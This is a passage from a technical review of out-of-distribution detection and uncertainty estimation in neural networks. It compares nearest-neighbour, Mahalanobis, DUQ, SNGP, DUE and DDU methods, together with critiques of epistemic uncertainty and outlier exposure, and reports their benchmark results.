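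Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the bell curves. They store the features of the training images, scale each list of features to length 1, and measure how far a new input is from its *k*-th nearest neighbour among them:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert, \qquad z = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

They used *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 1,000 for ImageNet. With a large *k*, a few stray training images cannot make an otherwise empty region look familiar.

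Scaling the features to unit length was essential, and on ImageNet it lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points. In the networks tested, familiar images had longer features than unfamiliar ones, and long features can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two familiar features of length 10 at an angle of 60° are 10 units apart, while an unfamiliar feature of length 2 at an angle of 75° to one of them is only 9.7 units from it. After scaling, these distances become 1.00 and 1.22, so the unfamiliar image is farther away.

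On CIFAR-10, an average of 29% of foreign images passed the nearest-neighbour test, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. The Mahalanobis distance did much better on house numbers (9% against 28%), but much worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%). On ImageNet, the averages were 55% for the nearest-neighbour test and 87% for the Mahalanobis distance. Both methods did better when Sun and colleagues trained the encoder with a supervised contrastive objective, which pulls images of the same class together. The ImageNet averages then fell to 38% and 63%.

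Sun and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, thresholding *r<sub>k</sub>* gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier that uses estimated densities. One assumption is that foreign features never occur in the region where familiar features are dense, and are equally likely anywhere outside it. The theorem therefore does not address the concern that the encoder may place a foreign image among the familiar ones.

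Both scores are quick to compute. On ImageNet, the ordinary network took about 7 milliseconds per image. The nearest-neighbour search raised this to 10, and the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 36. The full search uses 2,048 feature values from each of more than a million training images, but searching a random 1% of the images worked nearly as well and added no measurable time.

### DUQ and the problem of collapse

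An engineer can also make distance part of the training. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, introduced, has no softmax. Each class *c* has a centre *e<sub>c</sub>*, a list of *n* numbers, and the network computes how close the input is to it:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

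The matrix *W<sub>c</sub>* gives each class its own selection of features, and *σ* sets the scale. With *σ* = 0.1, as in the paper, *K<sub>c</sub>* is 1 at the centre, 0.61 if each coordinate is off by 0.1, and 0.01 if each is off by 0.3. Training pushes *K<sub>c</sub>* towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others, while each centre is updated as a running average of its class's features. The prediction is the class with the largest *K<sub>c</sub>*, and the uncertainty is high when that largest value is small. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, but every *K<sub>c</sub>* can be near 0, which indicates that the input fits none of the classes.

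DUQ, which measures distance in learned features, reached an AUROC of 0.955 when clothes were the familiar data and handwritten digits were the unfamiliar data. An ordinary network of the same design reached 0.843, and an ensemble of five reached 0.861. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and house numbers were the unfamiliar data, DUQ without a constraint on its encoder scored 0.861, which was worse than the ordinary network's 0.906. Van Amersfoort and colleagues raised DUQ's score to 0.927 by adding the constraint.

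They call the suspected cause feature collapse, in which the encoder maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same representation. Their example has two input measurements, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, that both usually lie within a few units of zero, and a label that depends only on the sign of *x*<sub>1</sub>. A network can classify perfectly while ignoring *x*<sub>2</sub>. It then gives (1, 1000) the same representation as (1, 0), so no distance computed from the representations can distinguish them, even though 1000 is far outside the usual range. Whether the two inputs should be distinguished depends on the problem. If *x*<sub>2</sub> is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know that it is abnormal, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, ignoring it is correct.

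### The two-sided bound

The holders of the distance view therefore attach a condition. For any two inputs *x* and *x*′, the encoder *h* should satisfy

$$L_1\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

with *L*<sub>1</sub> greater than zero. Mathematicians call such a mapping bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound rules out collapse, because inputs that are far apart must have features that are at least somewhat apart. The upper bound keeps the encoder smooth, so that an invisible change to an image cannot move its features a long way. An encoder that ignores *x*<sub>2</sub> satisfies the upper bound and fails the lower one.

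DUQ encourages both with a gradient penalty. During training, the engineer adds to the loss

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub> measures how quickly the sum of the *K<sub>c</sub>* values changes as the input changes, and the penalty pushes its squared length towards 1 from both sides. A one-sided penalty, which only discourages steep changes, did not work. This is expected, because a function that gives every input the same output has no steep changes to penalise. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of the two-sided penalty is speculative. The two-sided penalty enforces sensitivity along only one direction at each input, so the encoder could still ignore changes in all other directions.

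The penalty also makes training harder. One pass through the training data took 103 seconds instead of 27, almost as long as training five ordinary networks. Once trained, DUQ was only about 25% slower than a single ordinary network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. When *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) tried DUQ on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network, training did not produce a reasonable model until spectral normalization replaced the penalty.

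Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch its input. A weight matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. After each training step, the training code estimates this value and, if it exceeds a limit *c*, scales the matrix down to bring the value to *c*. For example, if the largest singular value is 4 and *c* is 0.9, the code multiplies the matrix by 0.9/4 = 0.225.

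On its own this guarantees only smoothness. The lower bound comes from combining it with residual connections, which many modern networks have anyway. A residual block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it: *h*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*). Suppose the correction changes by at most *α* times the distance between two inputs, with *α* below 1. It can then cancel only part of that distance, so at least (1 − *α*) of it survives the block, and the distance grows by a factor of at most (1 + *α*). Liu and colleagues apply this to a whole stack of *B* blocks:

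$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)^{B}, \qquad L_2 = (1+\alpha)^{B}$$

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With *α* = 0.5, the distance between two inputs after one block is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original. After twelve blocks, the bounds are about 0.0002 and 130 times the original, which allows distances to collapse almost to zero. These are worst cases, and a trained network may do much better, but the theorem alone does not establish that it does.

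Other constructions give firmer guarantees but are slower. Reversible networks cannot map two different inputs to the same representation, but they use much more memory and can be hard to train. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds both bounds on sensitivity into the network and uses this network in DUQ in place of the gradient penalty.

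### A Gaussian process as the last layer

Liu and colleagues combine the constrained encoder with a Gaussian process in a method they call SNGP, for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. The kernel compares features instead of raw inputs, so two training images with features *h<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>j</sub>* have the kernel value exp(−‖*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*‖²/2). Exact computation is out of the question for large data sets, because its cost grows with the cube of the number of training examples. SNGP replaces the process with a list of 1,024 random waves,

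$$\Phi(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos\!\big(-W h(x) + b\big), \qquad D = 1024$$

where *W* and *b* are random numbers that stay fixed. Only the weights that combine the waves into class scores are learned, and for each class *k* the uncertainty about those weights has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{Var}_k(x) = \Phi(x)^{\top}\Sigma_k\,\Phi(x), \qquad \Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_{i} p_{i,k}(1-p_{i,k})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^{\top}$$

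The sum runs over the training images, and *p<sub>i,k</sub>* is the probability the model assigns to class *k* for image *i*. Each training image reduces the variance for inputs with similar waves, and an input that resembles none of them keeps nearly the full variance it had before training. The model then averages its class probabilities over random class scores drawn with this variance.

In a test on written requests to a chatbot, the familiar requests covered 150 services and the 1,500 unfamiliar ones were about other topics. An ordinary language network distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.897. Spectral normalization alone raised this to 0.922, the Gaussian process alone to 0.941, and the two together to 0.969. This supports the claim that a distance-based output layer and a distance-preserving encoder contribute separately. Using both increased the time per request from 10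 to 17 milliseconds, compared with 84 for an ensemble of ten. On CIFAR-10 images, the time rose from 3.9 to 6.3 milliseconds.

The standard demonstration uses two moons, a data set of points in the plane forming two interlocking crescents, one for each class. An ordinary network is uncertain only in a narrow band along the boundary between the crescents and confident everywhere else, including far from both. An ensemble gives much the same result because its members all learn nearly the same boundary. SNGP and DUQ with its two-sided penalty are confident on the crescents and uncertain both between them and away from them. Without the penalty, DUQ is confident in blobs that extend well beyond the data, and a Gaussian process on top of an unconstrained encoder also remains confident in places without data.

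The pictures are persuasive, but the problem is unusually easy for the method. Straight-line distance between inputs in the plane is already the right distance, which is not guaranteed for images, and an ordinary Gaussian process solves the problem without an encoder.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, explain why putting a Gaussian process on a learned encoder can make collapse worse. The training objective includes a complexity penalty that shrinks as the determinant of the matrix of kernel values between training points shrinks. For two points with kernel value *k*, the determinant is 1 − *k*², which is 0.99 when *k* = 0.1 and 0.02 when *k* = 0.99. Moving features closer together can therefore improve the objective, regardless of how similar the inputs are.

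They also criticise SNGP's random waves. The model has 1,024 adjustable weights, and enough training data will determine all of them, which fixes the prediction everywhere, even in regions with no data. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the middle of the data, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was high after 1,000 training points but almost zero after a million. Their own method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), summarises the training data with a few learned reference points and keeps the original kernel, so the uncertainty in the gap stayed high. For CIFAR-10, ten reference points were enough, and training took only about 3% longer than for an ordinary network.

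To test the constraint on the encoder, they trained two older Gaussian-process methods with and without it. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers, the constraint raised one method's AUROC from 0.498, which is about chance, to 0.959, and the other's from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the unconstrained encoder was also a different and somewhat less accurate network, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. They also concede that layers which shrink the image are not bi-Lipschitz, and that they used a limit of 3 for spectral normalization, whereas the proof for residual blocks needs a value below 1. The extent to which a trained encoder meets the condition therefore has to be measured.

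### One score for unfamiliarity and another for ambiguity

DUQ cannot tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. If two centres are 0.6 apart in every coordinate, an image exactly halfway between them has *K<sub>c</sub>* = 0.01 for both classes. An image that lies 0.3 beyond one centre in every coordinate, on the side away from the other centre, has *K<sub>c</sub>* = 0.01 for the nearer class and practically 0 for the other. DUQ's uncertainty depends only on the largest value, so it is the same for both images. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, propose to measure the two properties separately. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. Afterwards, it fits one bell curve to the features of each class, this time with a separate covariance matrix *Σ<sub>y</sub>* for every class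 *y*. The density of a new input's features *z* is

$$q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

where *q*(*y*) is the share of training images in class *y*. A low density marks the input as unfamiliar, and the engineer should then disregard the prediction. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax probabilities shows whether the input is ambiguous. Fitting the curves takes one pass through the training data, and Hofman and colleagues note that each new input then needs only a single pass through the network.

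Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on a mix of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, then tested them on images of clothes. Entropy for the clothes varied across its whole range, so some clothes scored like clear digits and others like ambiguous ones. Density separated the clothes from the digits almost completely, but only in the constrained network. In two older designs without residual connections, the densities of clothes and digits overlapped. Density did not distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones in any of the networks, so the method needs both entropy and density.

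The separation matters when choosing which images to label. In a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, choosing by density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels. Choosing by entropy never raised accuracy above about 50%, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits that did little to improve the classifier.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, using results from the DUE and DDU papers. The last three columns give the AUROC.

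| Method | Training time | House numbers (DUE paper) | House numbers (DDU paper) | CIFAR-100 (DDU paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 1× | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 3.5× | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 1× | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DUE | 1× | 0.958 | – | – |
| DDU | – | – | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 5× | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.921 |

In each paper, the proposed method outperforms earlier single-network methods. The distance-based methods perform close to an ensemble with a fraction of the computation, but their advantage over plain entropy is small when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones, as CIFAR-100 images do. On photographs chosen to lie outside ImageNet's classes, DDU scored only 0.594 with a standard network, while an ensemble of three scored 0.555 and entropy was at chance.

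Few of these researchers want to rely only on distance from the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), an extended account of SNGP, describes distance to the training data and to the decision boundary as equally important. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ, DUE and DDU among the best methods for OOD detection even though they need little compute, but still regard ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty in general.

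### When the length of the features spoils the distance

Few engineers could repeat the training runs behind many of the strongest image classifiers, so they have to use the features as they are instead of constraining the encoder. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, report that nobody has yet made DDU-style density models work on such features at ImageNet scale. A likely reason is that these models use a separate covariance matrix for each class. ImageNet has roughly a thousand images per class, and a thousand points in a space of 2,048 dimensions have no spread in more than half of the directions. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem by pooling all the classes into one matrix, but this assumes that they all spread in the same way.

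Müller and Hein found that distance in a learned representation can fail badly as a sign of unfamiliarity. They tested two classifiers on NINCO, a collection of photographs that its makers checked to exclude ImageNet's classes. With a vision transformer called ViT-B16-augreg, 31.3% of the images passed as familiar. The figure was 58.2% with SwinV2-B, a comparable network, even though it was the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%).

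The difference lay in how much the lengths of the features varied. If features follow a bell curve in a space with many dimensions, their lengths hardly vary. For example, with 1,024 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the length is about 32, give or take 0.7. The lengths roughly fit this pattern in ViT-B16-augreg but varied far more in SwinV2-B, both within classes and between them.

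Suppose, for example, that a class centre lies at (3, 0) and the shared standard deviation is 1 in both directions. A familiar image with features at (8, 0) points in the same direction as the centre, but its feature vector is unusually long, so its squared distance is 25. A foreign image at (0, 1) points in a completely different direction, but its vector is short, so its squared distance is only 10. The detector would reject the familiar image before the foreign one. In SwinV2-B, scores varied with feature length in this way for both familiar and foreign images. Müller and Hein found that more foreign images passed the detector when their features were artificially shortened, and fewer when they were lengthened.

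This also explains failures on images that should be easy to detect. Black or single-colour images activate the network weakly, so their feature vectors are short and look familiar. SwinV2-B failed on ten of 17 kinds of simple artificial image, where failure means that more than 10% of the images of that kind passed as familiar.

The remedy is to divide every feature list by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances, much as Sun and colleagues did for nearest neighbours. In the example, the familiar image and the class centre both move to (1, 0), and the foreign image, at (0, 1), is now farther from the centre than the familiar one. For SwinV2-B, the share of NINCO images that passed fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as for the vision transformer, and the network no longer failed on any of the 17 artificial kinds. The classes' spreads also became more similar, so a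 single covariance matrix described them better.

Scaling lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five collections of foreign images, and it helped all but three of the classifiers. Two of those three were vision transformers trained with the same recipe as ViT-B16-augreg, whose feature lengths were already regular. Müller and Hein also tried the relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant that subtracts the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all the data. Scaling lowered its FPR95 too, but only from 41.8% to 38.9%.

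These results change the comparison with nearest neighbours, which averaged 48.9% over the same 44 networks. On a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, the type of encoder on which nearest neighbours had done better in 2022, 95.5% of foreign images passed the ordinary Mahalanobis test. With scaled features, 44.5% passed, slightly better than the 47.0% for nearest neighbours. This suggests that, for that network at least, fitting bell curves to the features was less of a problem than the features' lengths.

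In the best result on NINCO, from the large network ConvNeXtV2-L, the detector still accepted 18.4% of the foreign images as familiar. Scaling corrects how the detector measures distance, but a foreign image remains as close to a known class as before if the encoder gives it features that point in the same direction as those of that class.

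## The view that a classifier was never trained to recognise new inputs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that we should expect classifiers to give some images from outside their classes the same features as a known class. Training rewards a classifier for separating its own classes. A network that only has to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from either. If the dog shares some of the features that mark trucks, the network may classify it as a truck with high confidence.

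On their account, feature distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, and output scores, such as the largest class probability, measure whether the model is unsure which of its labels to assign. Whether the input came from a different distribution is a separate matter. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, write down the score that would settle it:

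$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

Here *p*<sub>id</sub> is the density of familiar inputs and *p*<sub>ood</sub> is the density of foreign ones. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other score detects more foreign inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The formula contains no class labels or classification loss, which supports Li and colleagues' view. But it does contain *p*<sub>ood</sub>, which engineers rarely know in advance, so any practical detector has to rely on assumptions about the foreign inputs.

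### When foreign and familiar features overlap

Li and colleagues trained a small image network on three of CIFAR-10's classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its own classes, but the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. When they plotted the two main directions of the feature space, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. This is a deliberately hard case, because the features that separate a cat from an airplane or a truck need not separate it from a dog.

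To find out how common the problem is in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet and three collections of unfamiliar images: photographs of textures, photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which shows objects from outside ImageNet's thousand classes. For each pairing of classifier and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to tell familiar from unfamiliar images using the features of both. No real detector has this information, yet the oracle still could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder collections. They call the remaining error irreducible and conclude that no feature-based method can remove it.

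That conclusion is too strong, because the oracle is linear. In the earlier example, healthy lungs lie around −5 and diseased ones around +5 on a single coordinate. If the foreign images lie around 0, a linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, because it can only rank inputs from left to right, while the distance to the nearest class centre separates the foreign images from the rest almost perfectly. A linear classifier is much more capable in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the oracle is a reasonable estimate of what the features contain there, but not a bound on it.

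A second source of error remains even when the features contain the difference, because the Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including those unrelated to what makes the input foreign. If familiar features follow a bell curve and foreign ones differ only by a shift of four standard deviations along one direction, the AUROC is 0.995 when that is the only direction, about 0.88 when there are 32 directions, and about 0.64 when there are 512. The AUROC falls because each added direction contributes ordinary variation to the distance, which makes the same shift harder to detect.

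Li and colleagues measured this loss by using the foreign images to choose the directions. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on familiar and foreign features together, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever worked best. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the choice did not carry over from one foreign dataset to another. Keeping the 32 directions suited to ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but worsened it for textures and iNaturalist.

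Li and colleagues also tried two methods that look for useful directions using familiar data alone: the relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which combines features with the classifier's outputs. On ImageNet-OOD, these helped the two older convolutional networks but did little for the transformers and sometimes made them worse. They did not try dividing the features by their length, which gave Müller and Hein large gains without requiring any unfamiliar images. Some of the loss that Li and colleagues attribute to irrelevant directions may therefore come from irregular feature lengths, which engineers can correct.

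### Doubt about the label

The classifier head computes output scores from the features, so overlap in the features affects the scores too. The scores also have a separate problem, because familiar images can be ambiguous and unfamiliar ones can look clear-cut.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a mug on it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out such photographs. These images come from the same collection as the training data, so they are as familiar as any others, but the networks were much less certain about them than about ordinary ImageNet photographs. The detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

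The networks made the opposite error with striped textures. "Striped" is not an ImageNet class, yet the networks' confidence on these images was indistinguishable from their confidence on familiar ones, and every output score did about as well as chance at telling the two apart. In a smaller test, a network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, with nearly the same distribution of confidence as for actual trucks.

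Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and the three foreign collections, the largest class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so about two-thirds of the foreign images passed as familiar. The averages for three other output scores also exceeded 60%. The rates varied widely by collection. When the score was the largest raw output, about 49% of the textures passed on average, compared with 74% of the ImageNet-OOD images.

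The results for text look even worse. Li and colleagues used two collections of sentence pairs as foreign data for BART, a language network trained on other pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs based on image captions, FPR95 was 95% to 96%, which is what a random score would achieve. For pairs adapted from a question-answering collection, it was 83% to 88%. The caption result is weak evidence of failure, since those pairs involve the same task with the same three labels, and *COOkeD* would count them as familiar.

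### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish as data accumulate?

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot measure whether an input is foreign to the training data, even if one could compute it perfectly. As familiar data accumulate without limit, the posterior over the model's parameters contracts to a point and the epistemic uncertainty disappears, but foreign inputs still exist. They therefore reject the proposal to ignore ambiguity and use only epistemic uncertainty, even though this would avoid false alarms on ambiguous photographs such as that of a cluttered desk.

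They illustrated the argument with a linear layer trained to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks using fixed features from an ImageNet network. They estimated the posterior with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed, and detection of new inputs declined towards that of a single network with no posterior.

Familiar data determine only what they bear on, so the weak step is the claim that they determine everything. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a minimal counterexample. Inputs are of two kinds, A and B, and every training example is of kind A. The labels for A are coin flips. Every B has the same label, but one hidden coin toss decided which label it is. A examples give no information about that toss, so the mutual information at B stays at one bit however many of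 them are collected, while a single labelled B reduces it to zero.

In a version with Gaussian processes, adding more training points from the sampled range even slightly increased the uncertainty at an input just outside it. The mutual information at that input rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32.

Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction, and even slight variation can greatly affect the posterior variance. One example is a model that predicts *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 1. The feature *x*<sub>1</sub> has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the posterior variance of the prediction at a foreign input, (1, 3), when *x*<sub>2</sub> was always 0 in training and when it varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The last column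 gives the variance at a familiar input, (1, 0.01), in the second case.

| Training examples | Foreign input, *x*<sub>2</sub> never varied | Foreign input, *x*<sub>2</sub> varied slightly | Familiar input, *x*<sub>2</sub> varied slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.01 | 8.92 | 0.0100 |
| 10,000 | 9.00 | 4.50 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.00 | 0.089 | 0.000002 |

Given enough examples, the posterior contracts in any direction where the data vary even a little, but it never contracts in a direction where they don't vary at all. Young proves a similar result for the two kinds of input. If one training example in a million is of kind B, and labels for B are wrong 10% of the time, at least a quarter of the original mutual information remains until the training set reaches about 780,000 examples. By ten million examples, at most 5% remains.

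This explains why the argument works for some models and fails for others. A linear layer on a few hundred features has a fixed number of weights, and the small variations in a large data set determine nearly all of them. The same happens to the weights on SNGP's random waves, but not to a Gaussian process that keeps its original kernel.

The table also suggests that contraction need not ruin detection. At a million examples the foreign input's variance has fallen a hundredfold, but it is still about 45,000 times the familiar input's, compared with about 900 times at a hundred examples. A detector that ranks inputs by variance would therefore lose nothing. Contraction does weaken a detector that folds the variance into the class probabilities, because ordinary uncertainty about the label hides a small epistemic part. The illustration by Li and colleagues uses a score that combines the two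 in this way, the largest class probability of the averaged prediction.

Another difficulty is that an ensemble's disagreement depends on how engineers train it. For linear models with more weights than training examples, Young shows that the disagreement at an input *x* is *α*²‖*Px*‖², where *Px* is the part of *x* in directions in which the training data never vary and *α* is the spread of the random starting weights. The true posterior variance is *τ*²‖*Px*‖², where *τ* is the spread of the prior. If *α* is 0.1 and *τ* is 1, the disagreement is 1% of the true variance. This error is serious for anyone who reads the disagreement as a probability statement, but the factor is the same for every input, so it does not change how the inputs rank.

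The ranking no longer holds when training teaches every ensemble member the same uncertain prediction. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the two-kinds problem with noisy labels and let the hidden coin toss vary, so the best prediction at B was 50/50. All the members learned this prediction, and their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true mutual information stayed at 0.368. This setup is more like training networks across many related tasks than training an ordinary ensemble once on one data set.

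### What mutual information still separates

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) experimentally compares three measures of epistemic uncertainty. Each is the loss a model could expect to avoid if it learned the true class probabilities, but they use different losses. Log loss gives the mutual information. Brier loss gives the average squared difference between the individual models' predictions and their mean. Zero-one loss, which counts only wrong answers, gives a measure that is zero whenever all the models favour the same class.

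If one model gives disease a probability of 99% and another gives it 60%, the mutual information is 0.21 bits and the squared measure is 0.08. The zero-one measure is 0, because both models would answer "disease". Hofman and colleagues suggest that the zero-one measure is worse at detecting inputs from outside the training data because it ignores how confident each model is. The table gives some of their AUROCs for an ensemble of five networks and for a Laplace approximation of the last layer.

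| Familiar data | Foreign data | Method | Mutual information | Squared difference | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Laplace | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.678 |
| ImageNet | House numbers | Laplace | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Food photographs | Places | Laplace | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.994 |

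Mutual information had the highest AUROC in every comparison they ran, ranging from 0.711 to 0.999. The ImageNet results matter most for the argument from data size, because that network had learned from more than a million images. The posterior covered only its last layer, as in the illustration by Li and colleagues, yet mutual information was higher for nearly all the house numbers than for the familiar photographs.

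The study shows that mutual information beats two other epistemic measures, which is a fairly easy test to pass. It reports no feature distances. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, mutual information scores 0.872, well below the 0.944 that Mukhoti and colleagues got from plain entropy, though with a different network. Its score of 0.789 on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside ImageNet's classes, is low enough to be consistent with many of the failures that Li and colleagues describe. Hofman and colleagues cite that critique themselves and warn against treating mutual information as the best measure for every kind of shift.

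### Agreement on the wrong answer

Even where training data are plentiful, a model can be wrong when its estimated epistemic uncertainty is low. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that these estimates are incomplete by construction. A model's error beyond the noise in the data consists of variance and bias. Variance is how much the prediction would change with another training set or random start. Bias is how far the average of those predictions lies from the truth. Most estimates of epistemic uncertainty measure spread among models, so they leave out bias, and they usually capture only some of the variance.

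Their main example is a curve with one input that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data contain almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. The networks in an ensemble all fitted much the same smooth line through the oscillations. Because their predictions agreed, the epistemic uncertainty there was low, even though the predictions were wrong.

The missing error turned up in the estimate of noise. A network trained to predict both a mean and a variance learns, on average,

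$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\sigma^2(x)\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2$$

where *σ*² is the true noise variance, *f* the true curve and *f̂* the network's. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the curve is off by 0.5, the network reports noise of 0.51. The model then presents its own mistake as ambiguity in the data.

To check the variance, they drew 20 separate training sets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 examples per set, the variance across all the networks was 0.041. The variance within an ordinary ensemble, whose members share one training set, was 0.007. With 500 examples, these variances fell to 0.013 and 0.004, while the ensemble's average bias fell only from 0.147 to 0.100. More data therefore made the ensemble more confident without a matching gain in accuracy.

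Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and to check for bias separately. Treating the estimates as lower bounds suits ensembles but not every method they tested. With 100 examples, the Laplace approximation gave an average variance of 4.2, about a hundred times the reference value. Jiménez and colleagues also list a change in the input distribution as a separate source of uncertainty, and Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in *Position*, likewise want uncertainty about the domain counted separately from the epistemic and aleatoric kinds. Some newer methods compare the input with the training data as part of making a prediction. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, for instance, widen the set of plausible answers when few training features lie near the input.

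### Training on foreign examples

If the trouble is that classifiers never learn about foreign inputs, one could include some in the training. Outlier exposure does this by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x'),u)\big]$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and *u* assigns the same probability to every class. The first term rewards correct answers on familiar images *x*, and the second rewards predictions close to *u* on the outliers *x*′. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with *α* = 0.5 and a separate collection of everyday images as outliers. The network became better at detecting images from most collections of new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look quite unlike the outliers.

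This training reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and by over 10% on images that showed the same classes with a changed appearance, such as blurred photographs or ones from another source. A network trained to give uncertain predictions for a wide range of unusual images also gives them for some images it could have classified. Li and colleagues consider this the wrong trade-off in many applications. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a classifier that still works to one that flags every image.

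Adding a class for "anything else" avoids forcing foreign images into the known classes. In one test, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans into the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. The extra class works when the engineer can roughly anticipate what will turn up, which may be realistic for X-rays of other body parts but is much less so for objects on a road.

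### Broader training and larger models

In defence of the usual detectors, they often work. The Mahalanobis distance easily picked out X-rays of other body parts, although nobody had trained CheXnet on any. Training does not reward a classifier for preserving such differences, but the classifier may preserve them anyway. It needs more kinds of feature when it has more classes to separate, and the three-class network that confused dogs with cats had very few kinds.

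Li and colleagues grant that extensive pretraining over many classes generally helps. The largest network they tested was ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. When the score was the largest class probability, it accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD images as in-distribution, compared with 83% for ResNet-18, a much smaller network trained only on ImageNet. But progress was slow, and even with the largest network, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six practical detectors fell well short of the oracle.

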